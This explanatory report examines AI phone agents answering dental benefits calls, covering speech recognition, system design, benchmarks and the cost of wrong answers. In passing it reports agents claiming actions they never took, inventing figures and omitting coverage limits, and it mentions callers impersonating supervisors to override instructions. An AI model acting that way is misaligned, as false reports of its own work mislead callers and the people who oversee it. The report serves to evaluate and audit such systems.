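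The software then has to turn the sound into text. The usual measure, the *word error rate*, is the share of words that a speech recognizer gets wrong, and it counts a dropped "uh" and a wrong digit equally. In *μ-Bench*, Sierra's public test of speech recognizers, Echavia, Satuluri and colleagues therefore count the utterances whose meaning changed. Among five recognizers tested on 4,270 utterances from 250 real phone conversations in five languages, Google's was the most accurate but among the slowest. Deepgram's was nearly eight times faster than Google's but less accurate across languages. A company choosing between them has to weigh accuracy against how long its callers will wait in silence.

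Small error rates per digit add up over a long number. If a recognizer gets 99% of digits right and its errors are independent, it will transcribe a nine-digit member number correctly about 91% of the time (0.99⁹), so roughly one number in twelve will contain a mistake. Asking for the date of birth as well stops nearly all of these mistakes from opening a stranger's record, since the stranger would have to share it. The caller still has to repeat the number and may ask for a representative.

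*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 failed calls between AI agents and simulated customers and found that identity checks were the main obstacle. Sierra, where Ray works, built the test with a researcher at Princeton. The AI agents often got names and email addresses wrong even after the caller had spelled them letter by letter, and could then do nothing else for that caller. The models dated from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may well do better. But part of the difficulty comes from the task itself, because a database lookup needs an exact match and can fail over a transcription error that wouldn't disrupt a conversation.

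Sierra's *Voice AI is only as good as what it hears* describes two ways to reduce speech recognition errors. One is to send the same audio to several recognizers and combine their outputs. In Sierra's internal tests, this reduced meaning-changing errors by about 25% compared with the best single recognizer. The other is to give the recognizer the answer on file. If the caller's record says "Caitlyn", the recognizer can choose that spelling over the identical-sounding "Kaitlyn". Sierra reports that this raised the success rate of identity checks by over 25% for its financial services customers.

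Using the answer on file makes sense for spelling but looks risky for digits. If the record has a birth year of 1984 and the caller says 1985, a recognizer primed with the record might produce 1984, and the caller would pass a check they should have failed. Sierra says it has extended the method to every turn of a call but doesn't explain in its post how it guards against this error. A keypad avoids the problem because each key sends a distinct tone. Sierra's voice software can fall back on the keypad when speech recognition fails, and an insurer might reasonably start with the keypad for member numbers.

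### A chain of models or a single one

Most voice systems use one of two designs. In a *chain*, a speech recognizer turns the caller's audio into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesizer reads it out. In a *speech-to-speech* design, one model takes in audio and produces audio. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026), a voice-system benchmark from the software company ServiceNow, also describes a hybrid, in which a model takes in audio directly but writes text for a separate synthesizer.

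A chain should be slower than a speech-to-speech model because each stage adds delay. To measure the difference, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, built three AI agents to negotiate freight prices in Spanish. Two were chains with the same recognizer, language model and synthesizer, but one used Pipecat to coordinate the stages and the other used LiveKit. The third used GPT-Live, a speech-to-speech model from OpenAI. In 77 calls per agent, a program played the same 47 recordings of a trucking company's side of the conversation and timed the replies from the listener's end.

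| | Pipecat chain | LiveKit chain | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for a reply | 2.6 seconds | 3.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Word error rate | 6.0% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| Error rate on spoken amounts | 13.0% | 12.6% | 2.9% |
| Calls in which a passing "ok" led to a recorded agreement | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | None |

The choice of design affected the wait less than one might expect. GPT-Live was faster than the Pipecat chain, but by a margin small enough to be chance. About 1.4 seconds of GPT-Live's wait was spent sending audio to OpenAI's service and back. In all three systems, a *tool call* (a request from the model to another program) added about a second. A benefit verification needs at least one tool call because the figures are in the insurer's system.

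The errors on amounts are more worrying because callers to a benefits line say many numbers, and in both chains the error rate for amounts was more than twice the rate for words in general. But one person recorded all the lines, and the researchers left every system on its default settings. A company that combined several recognizers, as Sierra says it does, might narrow the gap considerably.

Popoca Moran and colleagues also found that Pipecat's built-in measure of delay was 9% shorter than the listener's actual wait, and LiveKit's was 22% shorter. An insurer that wants to know how long its callers wait should therefore time the calls from the caller's end.

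All these waits are longer than the gap between speakers in ordinary conversation, which is usually under 0.2 seconds. Engineers can reduce some of the delay by starting work early. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) demonstrates this with a voice agent that predicts which lookup it will need before the speaker finishes a sentence. This cut the median wait on a device from 5.79 to 4.60 seconds. Sierra says its software runs independent tasks in parallel, sends the same request to several model providers and uses the fastest valid response, and fills longer waits with remarks such as "Let me pull up your order details".

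Sierra's software also loads a known customer's data as soon as the call begins. This would help less on calls from dental offices, because the phone number identifies the office but not the patient. Once the software has identified the patient, though, it could fetch the whole benefits record while Dana is still describing the crown.

#### Interruptions

Office staff who make these calls every day will cut in as soon as they have the figure they need. *Conversation Coach* (2026), which describes a voice system for practicing difficult workplace conversations, explains how a chain handles interruptions. The software monitors the line for new speech while the synthesizer is talking, stops the audio at once, and trims the stored conversation to the part it had played before the interruption. The trimming is easy to overlook. If Dana interrupts just before the five-year limit on crowns and the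 stored conversation still contains the full reply, the language model will continue as though she had heard about the limit, and it may never tell her.

Speech-to-speech models can listen while they talk, and the better ones handle interruptions without this extra machinery. They may also be better at ignoring sounds that aren't interruptions. With default settings, both chains in the freight test stopped at almost every "uh-huh" or "ok", and often took it as an answer. On a benefits call, if a receptionist murmured "okay" while typing, the agent could stop partway through a list of limits, or think the receptionist had confirmed the wrong tooth.

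#### Checking

The chain's main advantage is that it produces text between its stages. Software can inspect the written reply and block or correct it before the caller hears it. After a bad call, a reviewer can see whether the recognizer got a number wrong or the language model misused a correct one. A speech-to-speech model produces no separate text to inspect, so Bogavelli and colleagues score its replies from a transcript made afterward. They also check the audio in every design, because a synthesizer can mispronounce a dollar amount that the language model wrote correctly.

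Sierra says its platform can use speech-to-speech models, but that large companies usually need more reliability and visibility than these models offer. It also says software still can't use speech to query a company's records. GPT-Live had the same limitation in the freight test and passed its tool calls to a text model.

The chain seems better for dental benefits calls because a wrong figure does an office more harm than half a second of silence. However, GPT-Live's much lower error rate on amounts is a serious argument for using it instead. A hybrid that takes in audio directly but writes its replies as text might capture most of both advantages.

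### What to leave to the model

Older phone systems follow a fixed path of questions. Sierra's *Defense in depth in the age of agents*, from August 2026, says the company instead gives its AI agents goals and limits and lets them work out the path. Dana can therefore give the tooth before the date, or ask about a limit in the middle of the answer, and the language model will still understand. Language models interpret loose requests and phrase replies much better than hand-written rules do.

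An insurer should enforce identity checks in code. Sierra says, for example, that its platform doesn't give the AI agent tools that change an account until the customer has passed authentication. This is considerably stronger than a written instruction to the model because, as Sierra acknowledges, instructions sit in the same text as the customer's words, and an insistent caller can weaken their effect. A caller who pretends to be a supervisor may get the model to ignore an instruction, but the model can't use a tool it doesn't have. An insurer also needs to withhold the tools that read records until the caller is authenticated, because benefits are private.

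In a test by Popoca Moran and colleagues, a language model negotiated freight prices without knowing the highest acceptable price, 21,000 pesos, which was stored only inside one function. The model had to submit each offer to that function before speaking it, and the function returned only "accepted" or "rejected". The model therefore couldn't reveal the limit under pressure. A benefits lookup could work the same way, returning only the facts relevant to a crown and leaving out the rest of the patient's dental history.

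Fixed rules should also partly determine when the AI agent hands off a call. AAIF's *How to build reliable AI agent systems for production* advises having the software around the model check the model's confidence against a threshold and route uncertain cases to a person, rather than leaving the decision to the model alone. Dana's call falls under a simpler rule, which sends any question about another insurer's claims to a representative. Such rules will send some easy questions to representatives, but they also make it harder to let the AI agent guess to save money.

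#### Retrieving a figure

A language model writes by predicting likely text. If it were asked about a crown and had no access to any records, it might well reply that the plan pays 50% after a $50 deductible, because many American plans do. That answer would often be right, so a few test calls might not reveal that the model was guessing. The amount left of the maximum has no typical value, so a figure the model made up would nearly always be wrong.

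With retrieval, the $400 comes from a specific field in the patient's record, so an auditor can trace it. But the model still writes the sentence around the figure, and could swap the $400 and the $50 or leave out the five-year limit. Code can check that every number in the draft reply appears in the record, which would catch an invented figure but not a swap. A safer method is to write the sentence in advance, with a blank for each figure, and have code fill in the blanks. The result sounds stiffer, but an office copying down figures probably won't mind. If the office also wants the patient's share, code should calculate it.

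AI agents also need to retrieve the results of their own actions. In one of the failed calls that Ray and colleagues examined, the AI agent told a customer "I've updated your shipping address" without making a tool call. The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) points out that even a correctly formed tool call can lack authorization, be refused by the other system, or run without having the intended effect. The software in Dana's call therefore waits for the fax system to accept the fax before the AI agent mentions it.

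### When the retrieved figure is still wrong

Retrieval ensures that a figure comes from a record, but the record may be out of date, or the figure may not be the one the caller asked about.

An AI agent can look up the wrong tooth because "thirty" and "thirteen" sound alike on a bad line and both are valid tooth numbers. If the plan paid for a crown on tooth 30 four years ago but the software checks tooth 13, it will find no earlier crown. The office might then quote $800 when the patient will owe $1,200. This can happen even when the caller has passed every identity check and the software has made nothing up. Saying "three-zero" and naming the tooth's position takes a few seconds and would prevent most such errors.

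A quote can be wrong when the treatment falls in the next plan year. If an office calls in December about a crown in January, a lookup that defaults to today's date will return the $400 left this year. By the time of the treatment, the patient has a new maximum and a new $50 deductible, and owes $625 rather than the $800 quoted. The patient doesn't get an unexpectedly high bill, but may have put off the crown because of the quote. The software can avoid the error by asking for the treatment date and using it in the lookup. It also has to use the employer's benefit year, which may not start in January.

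A stale record is harder to detect from the conversation. Suppose the AI agent reads from a copy of the claims system that refreshes overnight, and the insurer pays another dentist's claim at nine in the morning. At ten the copy still shows $400 remaining, but nothing is left, so the patient will owe the full $1,200. A live connection would fix this case, though it would not help with a claim that the insurer has received but not yet processed. An AI agent could at least say when the record was last updated and mention any pending claims, as a careful representative would.

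Exceptions leave the language model the most room for error because they often appear in the plan's text instead of in a field. Some dental plans cover a porcelain crown on a back tooth only at the price of a metal one. If the metal crown's allowed fee is $900, a patient with plenty of the maximum left gets $425 from the plan instead of $575, and owes $775 instead of $625. The field for crowns shows 50% in both cases. To give a useful answer, the software has to find the exception, recognize that tooth 30 is a back tooth, and tell the office that the exception applies. Reading the figures back to the caller won't reveal a missed exception, because the figures match the record.

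### How Sierra builds and checks its AI agents

Sierra's *Constellation of models* describes a platform that combines more than 15 models, some from the leading AI companies, some open-weight and some Sierra's own. The platform assigns each task to a model that suits it. A fast model might handle a simple lookup, while a slower one reads a long policy. If one provider's service degrades, the platform switches to an equivalent model from another provider. On a benefits line, a small model could extract the tooth number and a larger one could interpret the exception for porcelain crowns. Two offices asking the same question on the same day could also get answers from different models, so an insurer would want to test the backup models as thoroughly as the first choices.

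Other models, which Sierra calls *supervisors*, review the conversation as it happens and can block or rewrite a reply. They have been part of the product since at least December 2024, when Bavor told Axios that there was "no silver bullet" for AI agents that make things up (*These tech executives want to support AI agents with more AI*, 2024). Sierra now describes several layers, in which one supervisor screens what the customer says, another reviews the proposed reply, and fixed code scans the output for sensitive data. Sierra concedes that supervisors share some of the weaknesses they are supposed to detect.

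A supervisor with access to the patient's record could stop an AI agent from reading out $500 instead of $400. But if the transcript wrongly says "tooth 13", a supervisor working from that same transcript won't catch the error. Even very good checks leave some errors at this scale. Sierra's *Enterprise grade agents* warns that a hallucination rate of one in ten thousand means an error every day for a busy company. At one error per ten thousand calls, Guardian's million calls a year would produce about 100 errors.

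A company can build an AI agent by writing code or by describing what it wants to Ghostwriter, which is also an AI agent. According to Sierra's *Agents as a Service*, Ghostwriter turns written procedures, call transcripts and photos of whiteboards into a working AI agent with limits on its behavior. The product page, Sierra's *Ghostwriter*, says the company's staff can review the result before it goes live. An insurer has plenty of old calls to supply, but they would contain the representatives' mistakes and shortcuts as well as their knowledge. Reviewers should therefore check the new AI agent against the plan documents and use the transcripts mainly as a guide to how callers talk.

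Before a release, the company can run simulated test calls with Voice Sims, a tool Sierra launched in September 2025, according to The Letter Two's *Sierra Debuts Voice Sims to Train AI Agents for Chaotic Customer Calls* (2025). Sierra's *How Voice Sims work* describes two connected software loops. One runs the AI agent, and the other plays a customer with a goal, a mood and a level of patience, using a synthetic voice with background noise and, where necessary, keypad tones. A language model then judges whether the call met its success criteria. Developers can replay the same call after every change and stop a release that fails.

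Benefits calls suit this method unusually well. A tester can create a fictional member with $400 in benefits left, run the crown call in fifty voices, and use code instead of a model's judgment to check whether the AI agent said $400 each time. The tester can also include awkward cases, such as a treatment date in the next plan year. But the fictional records contain only the problems the tester puts in them, and a simulation with them can't test whether the insurer's live data is a day old.

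Finding that out requires reviewing real calls. Sierra offers monitors that flag conversations for review, and a tool called Explorer that answers questions about large numbers of them. Its platform also records a *trace* of each call, listing the steps the software took and how long each one lasted. For a benefit verification, it would be most revealing to compare the figures in the trace with what the insurer paid when the claim for the crown arrived a few weeks later. Guardian would have to make that comparison itself or share its claims data with Sierra, and neither company has said whether it plans to.

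## How often AI phone agents give the right answer

Guardian has published no results, so any estimate of its AI agents' accuracy has to come from tests of similar software and reports from other health insurance phone lines. The tests improved considerably during 2026, but most still don't measure exactly what a dental office needs.

### What counts as right

To get a benefits call right, an AI agent must find the right patient, find the right plan, give the right figure, mention every limit that could change the bill, and hand off the call when it can't settle the question from the records. If it does each of these five things 98% of the time, and the failures are independent, it gets about 90% of calls right (0.98⁵).

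Failures are hardest to notice when the agent leaves out a limit on coverage. Suppose an office asks about the $1,200 crown, and the AI agent correctly reports 50% coverage, a $50 deductible still owed and $400 left of the annual maximum. It doesn't mention that the plan pays for only one crown per tooth every five years and paid for one on this tooth four years ago. The office therefore quotes the patient $800, when the patient will owe the full $1,200. The caller would have rated the call highly, and it could easily count as resolved under a contract. Ray and colleagues warn of this kind of failure, in which voice agents hold "a charming conversation while quietly failing the underlying task".

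Interruptions make such omissions more likely. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), a test design from November, a simulated caller interrupts the AI agent while it is reading out a result, either to pause it or to ask about something else. The agent then has to go back and finish.

Accuracy also has to be read alongside the share of calls that the AI agent answers itself, since an agent that handed off every call would never give a wrong answer. Take two invented agents, each receiving a million calls:

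| | Share of calls it answers | Share of its answers that are right | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold agent | 90% | 95% | 855,000 | 45,000 |
| Cautious agent | 70% | 99% | 693,000 | 7,000 |

The bold agent, with 95% accuracy, answers 200,000 more calls than the agent with 99% accuracy, but it also gives 38,000 more wrong answers. Nearly one in five of the additional answers is therefore wrong, so an insurer would probably do better to leave those calls to representatives.

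An answer can also be wrong because the insurer's record is wrong, even if the AI agent reads it correctly. SuperDial, which phones dentists to check Guardian's information about them, says such data goes out of date quickly as dentists move or leave a network. If a member asks whether a dentist is in the network and the AI agent reads out an old entry, an audit that compares the answer with the record would find no error.

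### τ-bench and the problem of consistency

The best-known test of AI agents in customer service, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), comes from Sierra's own researchers. A language model plays a customer with a goal, such as exchanging a jigsaw puzzle and correcting an address. The AI agent being tested has a written policy to follow and tools for looking things up and making changes. When the conversation ends, software compares the company's database with the state it should be in. An agent that exchanges the wrong puzzle fails, even if it was pleasant to talk to.

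This check is hard to cheat because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the conversation, but it suits benefits calls badly. A benefit verification normally changes nothing in the insurer's database, so an AI agent could make up every figure and still pass. Later versions of the test also use a language model to grade what the agent told the customer, but only in some tasks. A dental version would need to check the spoken answer every time.

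Yao and colleagues also proposed a measure of consistency, *pass^k*, which is the chance that an AI agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*. The score is the average over all tasks. Suppose the agent succeeds in three of four trials, and *k* is 2. The four trials form six possible pairs, and in three of those pairs both trials are successes, so the estimate is 50%.

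The chance that an AI agent succeeds on all *k* attempts falls quickly as *k* rises. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸). Similarly, if a dental office checks eight patients in a morning and each answer independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all eight are right is about 66%.

The 43% figure holds only if all tasks are equally hard. An AI agent that always succeeded at nine tasks in ten and always failed at the tenth would also average 90%, but its pass^8 would be 90%. This would be better for an insurer, which could find the type of call that always fails and route it to representatives. Until somebody found the problem, though, every employee on the affected plan would get the same wrong answer.

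In 2024, even the best models did poorly. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, completed fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 was below 25% in the retail part of the test. By spring 2026, according to Ray and colleagues, the best models working in text completed about 85% of the tasks in a later version of the test.

Sierra has revised the test twice. It dates τ²-bench, in which both the AI agent and the customer can use tools, to June 2025, and τ³-bench to March 2026. The 2026 version added voice calls and tasks that require searching documents. According to Barres, one of the researchers, it also included outside contributors' corrections to older tasks. These corrections matter because an AI agent can do the right thing and still fail a faulty task.

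### From text to the telephone

For the voice version, Ray and colleagues turned 278 tasks into simulated phone calls, with 114 in retail, 114 in telecoms and 50 for an airline. The tasks, tools and scoring were the same as in text, so the difference in scores measures how much ability a model loses when it has to talk. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. Three speech-to-speech models completed between 31% and 51% when the caller had a clear American voice and never interrupted, and between 26% and 38% under realistic phone conditions.

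Ray and colleagues later reported that newer models had raised the best voice score from 30% (an OpenAI model from August 2025) to 67% (a Grok model from xAI in April 2026). They attribute much of the latest increase to letting the voice model reason before it acts.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, ran the same test and got lower numbers. It gave that Grok model 52.1% in June, 15 points below Sierra's figure. Most of the gap presumably comes from differences in how the two companies set up the calls. Because of the gap, a buyer can't fairly compare one vendor's score from Sierra's leaderboard with another's from Artificial Analysis.

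Within a single leaderboard, the progress is clear. The table uses Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, which also reports how the models do on shorter tasks with real people, and how much those people like them:

| Model | τ-voice tasks completed | Short tasks completed with real callers | Preference rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (minimal) | 26.2% | 74.6% | 1089 |
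| GPT Realtime (August 2025) | 30.4% | 89.4% | 967 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 38.8% | 85.1% | 1000 |
| Grok Voice 1.0 | 52.1% | 80.7% | 903 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 94.8% | 1059 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra) | 74.5% | 87.4% | 1027 |
| Phonic 1 | 79.9% | 92.3% | 1012 |

The best τ-voice score on this leaderboard has risen from 52.1% in June to 79.9%. GPT-Live-1's score is less certain because it comes from a single run. GPT-Live-1 hands its reasoning to a separate model, and it scored 59.3% with a different one, Sol, at a lower reasoning setting. Much of the current difference between good and mediocre voice agents may therefore have little to do with hearing or speaking.

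The short tasks come from a blind experiment in which a volunteer carries out the same errand with two unidentified models and then says which one they preferred. One errand is to book a dental check-up for Tuesday at 9:30, or for the earliest free morning if that slot is taken. The success rate is the share of calls in which the model took the correct final action in the booking system.

OpenAI's August 2025 model completed 89% of these errands but only 30% of the τ-voice tasks, so the difficulty of the task affects the score at least as much as the choice of model. A question about how much of the annual maximum remains is probably closer in difficulty to booking a check-up, while a question about a plan's exception for porcelain crowns seems more like a τ-voice task. If this guess is right, a single accuracy figure for all benefits calls would hide large differences between types of question.

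The success rate on errands also seems to have stopped rising. The best model completed 94.7% in August 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the experiment, and the best now completes 94.8%. About one call in twenty still goes wrong on these simple errands, so an insurer should want evidence before it assumes that an agent will handle its own easy calls correctly.

Callers' opinions are a poor guide to accuracy. The volunteers liked Gemini 3.1 Flash Live best, though it failed a quarter of their tasks. An insurer that chose its AI agent by customer satisfaction could end up with one that callers like but that often makes mistakes.

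#### Whether these scores apply to Sierra

The models in the table come from other companies. Sierra's product combines many models with checks around them, so it might do better than any of these models alone. It usually works as a chain. When Ray and colleagues presented τ-voice, they said they had not yet published a comparison between chains and speech-to-speech models. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, which includes some other vendors' chains in their default settings, ElevenLabs' chain completed 90.5% of errands, Deepgram's 73.7% and Inworld's 69.9%. With scores this far apart, it is hard to predict how accurate a product is from the fact that it is a chain.

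One outside test, *Voice AI benchmark experiments* (2026) by the testing company Cekura, included a live phone line built on Sierra's platform. Cekura called nine companies' AI agents, each on a different platform, and took each one through ten scenarios three times, for 270 calls in all. It compared the agents on tone, turn-taking, speed and reliability, but not on whether their answers were right.

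Sierra has an obvious interest in the tests it writes. It chose the industries and tasks, and it runs the public leaderboard. The direction of any bias is less clear, because the low scores mostly belong to other companies' models. A test in which raw models fail half the time helps Sierra sell the platform it builds around them. But Sierra has published the code, and its *τ-bench leaderboard* lets outsiders submit results and replay the recorded conversations. Artificial Analysis was able to run the test and got a less flattering number, which makes the test more credible but casts doubt on the 67%.

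Researchers outside Sierra have begun to write replacements. *DuplexWorld* (2026) has 156 scenarios and 3,825 scored conversations, covering five business settings and navigation, on the grounds that today's voice agents have outgrown the earlier tests. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes two tests in the τ family that come closer to a benefits call than retail does:

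- *τ-Banking* has 97 tasks in which the AI agent must find the relevant policy among 698 documents. Plan booklets with exceptions pose much the same problem.
- *τ-Entity* has 200 tasks in which the agent must get one exact value over the phone, such as a name, a code or a date. It earns credit only if it records the value correctly three times: on a regular line, over heavy channel noise, and with heavy speech effects. With a 90% chance each time, that would happen for 73% of values.

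The same document describes τ-Voice 2.0, a new version of the main test with 50 tasks in each industry and a different model playing the caller. Scores on the new version aren't comparable with those in the table.

### Noise, accents and interruptions

Ray and colleagues tested what makes phone calls difficult by adding one complication at a time to the clean retail calls. "Noise" covers background sounds, muffling and lost audio. "Interruptions" includes coughs, murmurs of "mm-hmm" and remarks the caller makes to someone else.

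| Retail tasks completed | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audio | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| With accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| With interruptions | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| With all three | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Accents lowered scores the most on average, but mainly for xAI's model, which lost 18 points while Google's lost one. xAI's model also seems to have improved when callers interrupted it, which is hard to believe. With 114 tasks, chance alone can move a score by several points, so only the larger differences in the table deserve much attention. The accents also came from synthetic voices, and recordings of real speakers might give different results.

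The average for noise may understate the errors some callers face. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* gives an example in which speech recognizers made about four times as many errors over noise as over music. The background sound at a reception desk, such as a ringing phone or a compressor next door, is unlikely to resemble music.

Each model had a different problem with interruptions. OpenAI's model responded to everything the caller said to it, but correctly ignored only 6% of coughs, murmurs and asides. Google's ignored about half of them, but failed to respond to nearly a third of what the caller said to it. xAI's started talking before the caller had finished in 84% of turns.

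Newer models mostly score above 90% on tests of turn-taking, but these scores call for some caution. GPT-Realtime-1.5, the OpenAI model that ignored only 6% of stray sounds, scores 95.7% on Artificial Analysis' turn-taking test. That test plays the model separate samples of pauses, interruptions and murmurs. Ignoring stray sounds for several minutes on a noisy line while also working on a task appears to be harder.

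An insurer's main worry is that these errors fall repeatedly on the same callers. An average accuracy of 95% could mean 98% for most offices and 80% for those where staff have strong accents or the front desk is loud.

More accurate speech recognition would prevent only some of the failures. Of the 91 failed calls that Ray and colleagues examined, the AI agent caused 77 and the simulated caller caused the rest. Faulty reasoning accounted for 29 of the 77, mishearing for 26 and invented information for 12. In the other ten, the agent went silent or ran out of time. The researchers picked these calls from tasks where voice agents did worse than text models or where noise worsened the results, so the proportions may not hold for other calls.

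Some of these failures would matter more than others on a benefits line. If an AI agent can't match a name, the caller notices and asks for a representative, losing a few minutes, but the caller may not notice if the agent makes up a figure or forgets part of a request. Sierra's *Advancing agent benchmarking to knowledge and voice* lists forgotten parts of a request among the common failures. Leaving out a limit on crowns would be an example. A failed name check and an invented figure count equally in the τ-voice scores.

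Real callers are probably harder to serve than the simulated ones, who were more patient and never forgot anything. But Guardian's callers verify benefits all day, so they know what to ask for.

### What Cigna and eHealth measured

Sierra's work for Cigna is its closest public precedent for Guardian. Sierra has published two results from that work: it took 56 days to go live, and it cut the time needed to verify a patient's identity by 80%. Health Data Management points out that neither result shows whether a claim was resolved or whether a member got care sooner.

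Neither the 56 days nor the 80% shows whether the answers were right. The 56 days is how long installation took. The 80% is the cut in the time needed to check a caller's identity. Callers would notice that, since a check that used to take 90 seconds would now take 18. But a faster check could be more accurate, just as accurate or less so. To find out, Cigna would have to count the genuine callers the software turned away and the wrong people it let through.

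eHealth, a US agency that sells health insurance, has gone further in public. Its AI agent, Alice, comes from a company called Regal, so the results say nothing directly about Sierra. Vartabedian (2026), in *A health insurance agency's journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent*, describes how eHealth uses Alice to prescreen people on Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, many of whom call during an enrollment season of about 54 days.

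The pilot began in 2025 with calls outside office hours. Alice collected personal information, checked whether callers were likely to be eligible, and read out the required disclosures. eHealth (2025) reported that it now answered every after-hours call, and that the share of callers interested in buying a plan had risen from 18.5% to 34.5%. In a later release, eHealth (2025) put interest among after-hours callers at 30.9% and said that 77% of callers rated Alice "exceptional". The company has since extended Alice to general service calls and people who have already enrolled, according to destinationCRM's *eHealth Gives Callers the Regal Treatment*.

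destinationCRM also reports a comparison with people: callers screened by Alice bought plans at a 27% higher rate than callers screened by eHealth's staff. This is a real result for a sales business. It would be stronger evidence about Alice if eHealth had assigned callers to Alice or to staff at random, since people who phone at night may differ from people who phone at noon. And a purchase isn't a measure of accuracy. If Alice told a caller something false about a plan and the caller bought it, the call would raise both the purchase rate and, quite possibly, the satisfaction score.

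The two companies' figures show that AI agents can take large numbers of health insurance calls without widespread objection from callers. For a dental office, the nearest equivalent to eHealth's results would be a call that is picked up quickly and handled courteously, but the office could still quote a patient the wrong price.

### Compared with people

A fair judgment of an AI agent depends on how often human representatives make mistakes, and Guardian hasn't said how often its representatives misstate a benefit. An AI agent that gets 4% of calls wrong would halve the error rate if representatives get 8% wrong, but quadruple it if they get 1% wrong.

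The software vendor ElevenLabs says that human screeners at another Medicare agency, MyPlanAdvocate, sometimes passed ineligible callers to licensed staff, and it blames the screeners' incentives. This is weak evidence, because ElevenLabs gives no rate and was selling the replacement. It is still believable that incentives cause errors, since a representative with a target for call length has a reason to leave out the frequency limit.

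Human representatives and AI agents would make some of the same errors, such as missing a claim that hasn't reached the records they both use. A tired representative might also misread a figure on one call and get it right on the next, but an AI agent that misinterprets an employer's plan may repeat the mistake on every call about that plan until someone corrects it. The AI agent's mistakes are therefore more damaging at first, but also easier to find and fix permanently.

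A fair comparison between the AI agent and representatives requires assigning calls at random. Once the AI agent is taking the easy calls, representatives get mostly hard ones, and their error rate will look worse even if they are as good as before. Guardian could avoid this by sending a small random share of calls straight to representatives and having auditors check both groups. To tell an error rate of 4% from one of 5% with reasonable confidence, it would need to check about 6,700 calls per group, which is under 1% of a year's calls for each.

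### What one percent means

At a million calls a year, each 1% of wrong answers is 10,000 calls, or about 40 every working day.

| Share of calls with a right answer | Wrong answers a year | Wrong answers per working day |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 100 | Fewer than one |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 4 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 40 |
| 95% | 50,000 | 200 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 400 |

An error rate of a few percent would be unsurprising for a new service, though the public evidence can't narrow the range much. Predicting 201,000 wrong answers from the best τ-voice score, 79.9%, would be too pessimistic, because many of those tasks involve several steps and many failures would become handoffs to representatives. Sierra has used a rate of one error in ten thousand to illustrate the problem of scale, but that figure covers only made-up information. It leaves out errors such as mishearing which tooth a caller means,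 relying on outdated records or omitting a benefit limit.

The table counts each call as one question. If the average call covers two patients, a million calls contain two million answers, and up to twice as many could be wrong at the same error rate per answer.

### Measurements that would test Guardian's service

Guardian already holds most of the data it would need. These measurements would show more about accuracy than any number of satisfaction scores:

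- **Accuracy against the record.** Auditors check a random sample of calls against the patients' records, and also look for limits the AI agent should have mentioned. If about 5% of answers are wrong, 1,800 calls are enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point. If auditors find no errors in 3,000 calls, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. The sample has to be random, because calls that drew complaints leave out the errors nobody noticed.
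- **Accuracy against the claim.** Software compares each answer with what the plan later paid, setting aside cases in which the dentist did different work or another claim used up the maximum in the meantime. This is the only measurement here that would catch errors in the record itself.
- **Consistency.** Testers place the same simulated call eight times for each of many employers' plans. Pass^8 would show whether the errors are scattered or concentrated in a few plans.
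- **Handoffs.** Auditors count the calls that the AI agent should have passed on but answered, and those it passed on needlessly. Guardian should publish the share of calls answered next to the accuracy, since either number is easy to improve at the other's expense.
- **Differences between offices.** Guardian compares how often callers from each office fail the identity check or have to repeat themselves. An office with an unusually high rate may have a bad line, or staff whose accents the software handles badly.
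- **The same audit for representatives**, on randomly assigned calls, and preferably also on calls recorded before the AI agents took over, because once the service is fully live Guardian may no longer have representatives who handle the ordinary ones.

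## Who bears the cost of a wrong answer

When an insurer's AI agent gives a dental office a wrong figure, the patient usually pays for the mistake, because the plan determines what the insurer owes, regardless of what the agent said.

If the $1,200 crown from the earlier example is quoted at $625 because of a false report that the full annual maximum was still available, the insurer pays only the $400 that was left. That is $175 less than the quote assumed, and someone has to absorb the difference.

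| What happens next | Plan or insurer pays | Patient pays | Dentist receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office bills the patient for the rest | $400 | $800 | $1,200 |
| The office honors its quote | $400 | $625 | $1,025 |
| The insurer honors the AI agent's answer | $575 | $625 | $1,200 |

The patient owes the extra $175 by default. Under Guardian's *Your Group Insurance Plan* (2024), a guide for members at Santa Clara University, patients are responsible for whatever the plan doesn't pay. Even if Guardian paid $575 by mistake, the relief might be temporary, because Guardian can ask the member to return an overpayment or deduct it from future benefits.

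Whether the patient lost $175 depends on what they would have done with the right figure. Someone with a bad toothache would probably have gone ahead at $800, and lost only the chance to budget for it. But a patient in November whose crown could wait might have had it in January under a new maximum and paid $625, in which case the wrong answer cost them the full $175.

A dentist may honor the quote to keep the patient, but doing this regularly is risky. Mayer Brown's *Ninth Circuit Holds ERISA Does Not Preempt Negligent Misrepresentation Claim* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes how the insurer Cigna denied about $8.6 million in claims for 106 patients. Cigna had decided that their treatment center was not collecting the patients' shares of the cost, even though the plans required it to. Writing off $175 once after a misquote is very different, but the office should record why it did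 so.

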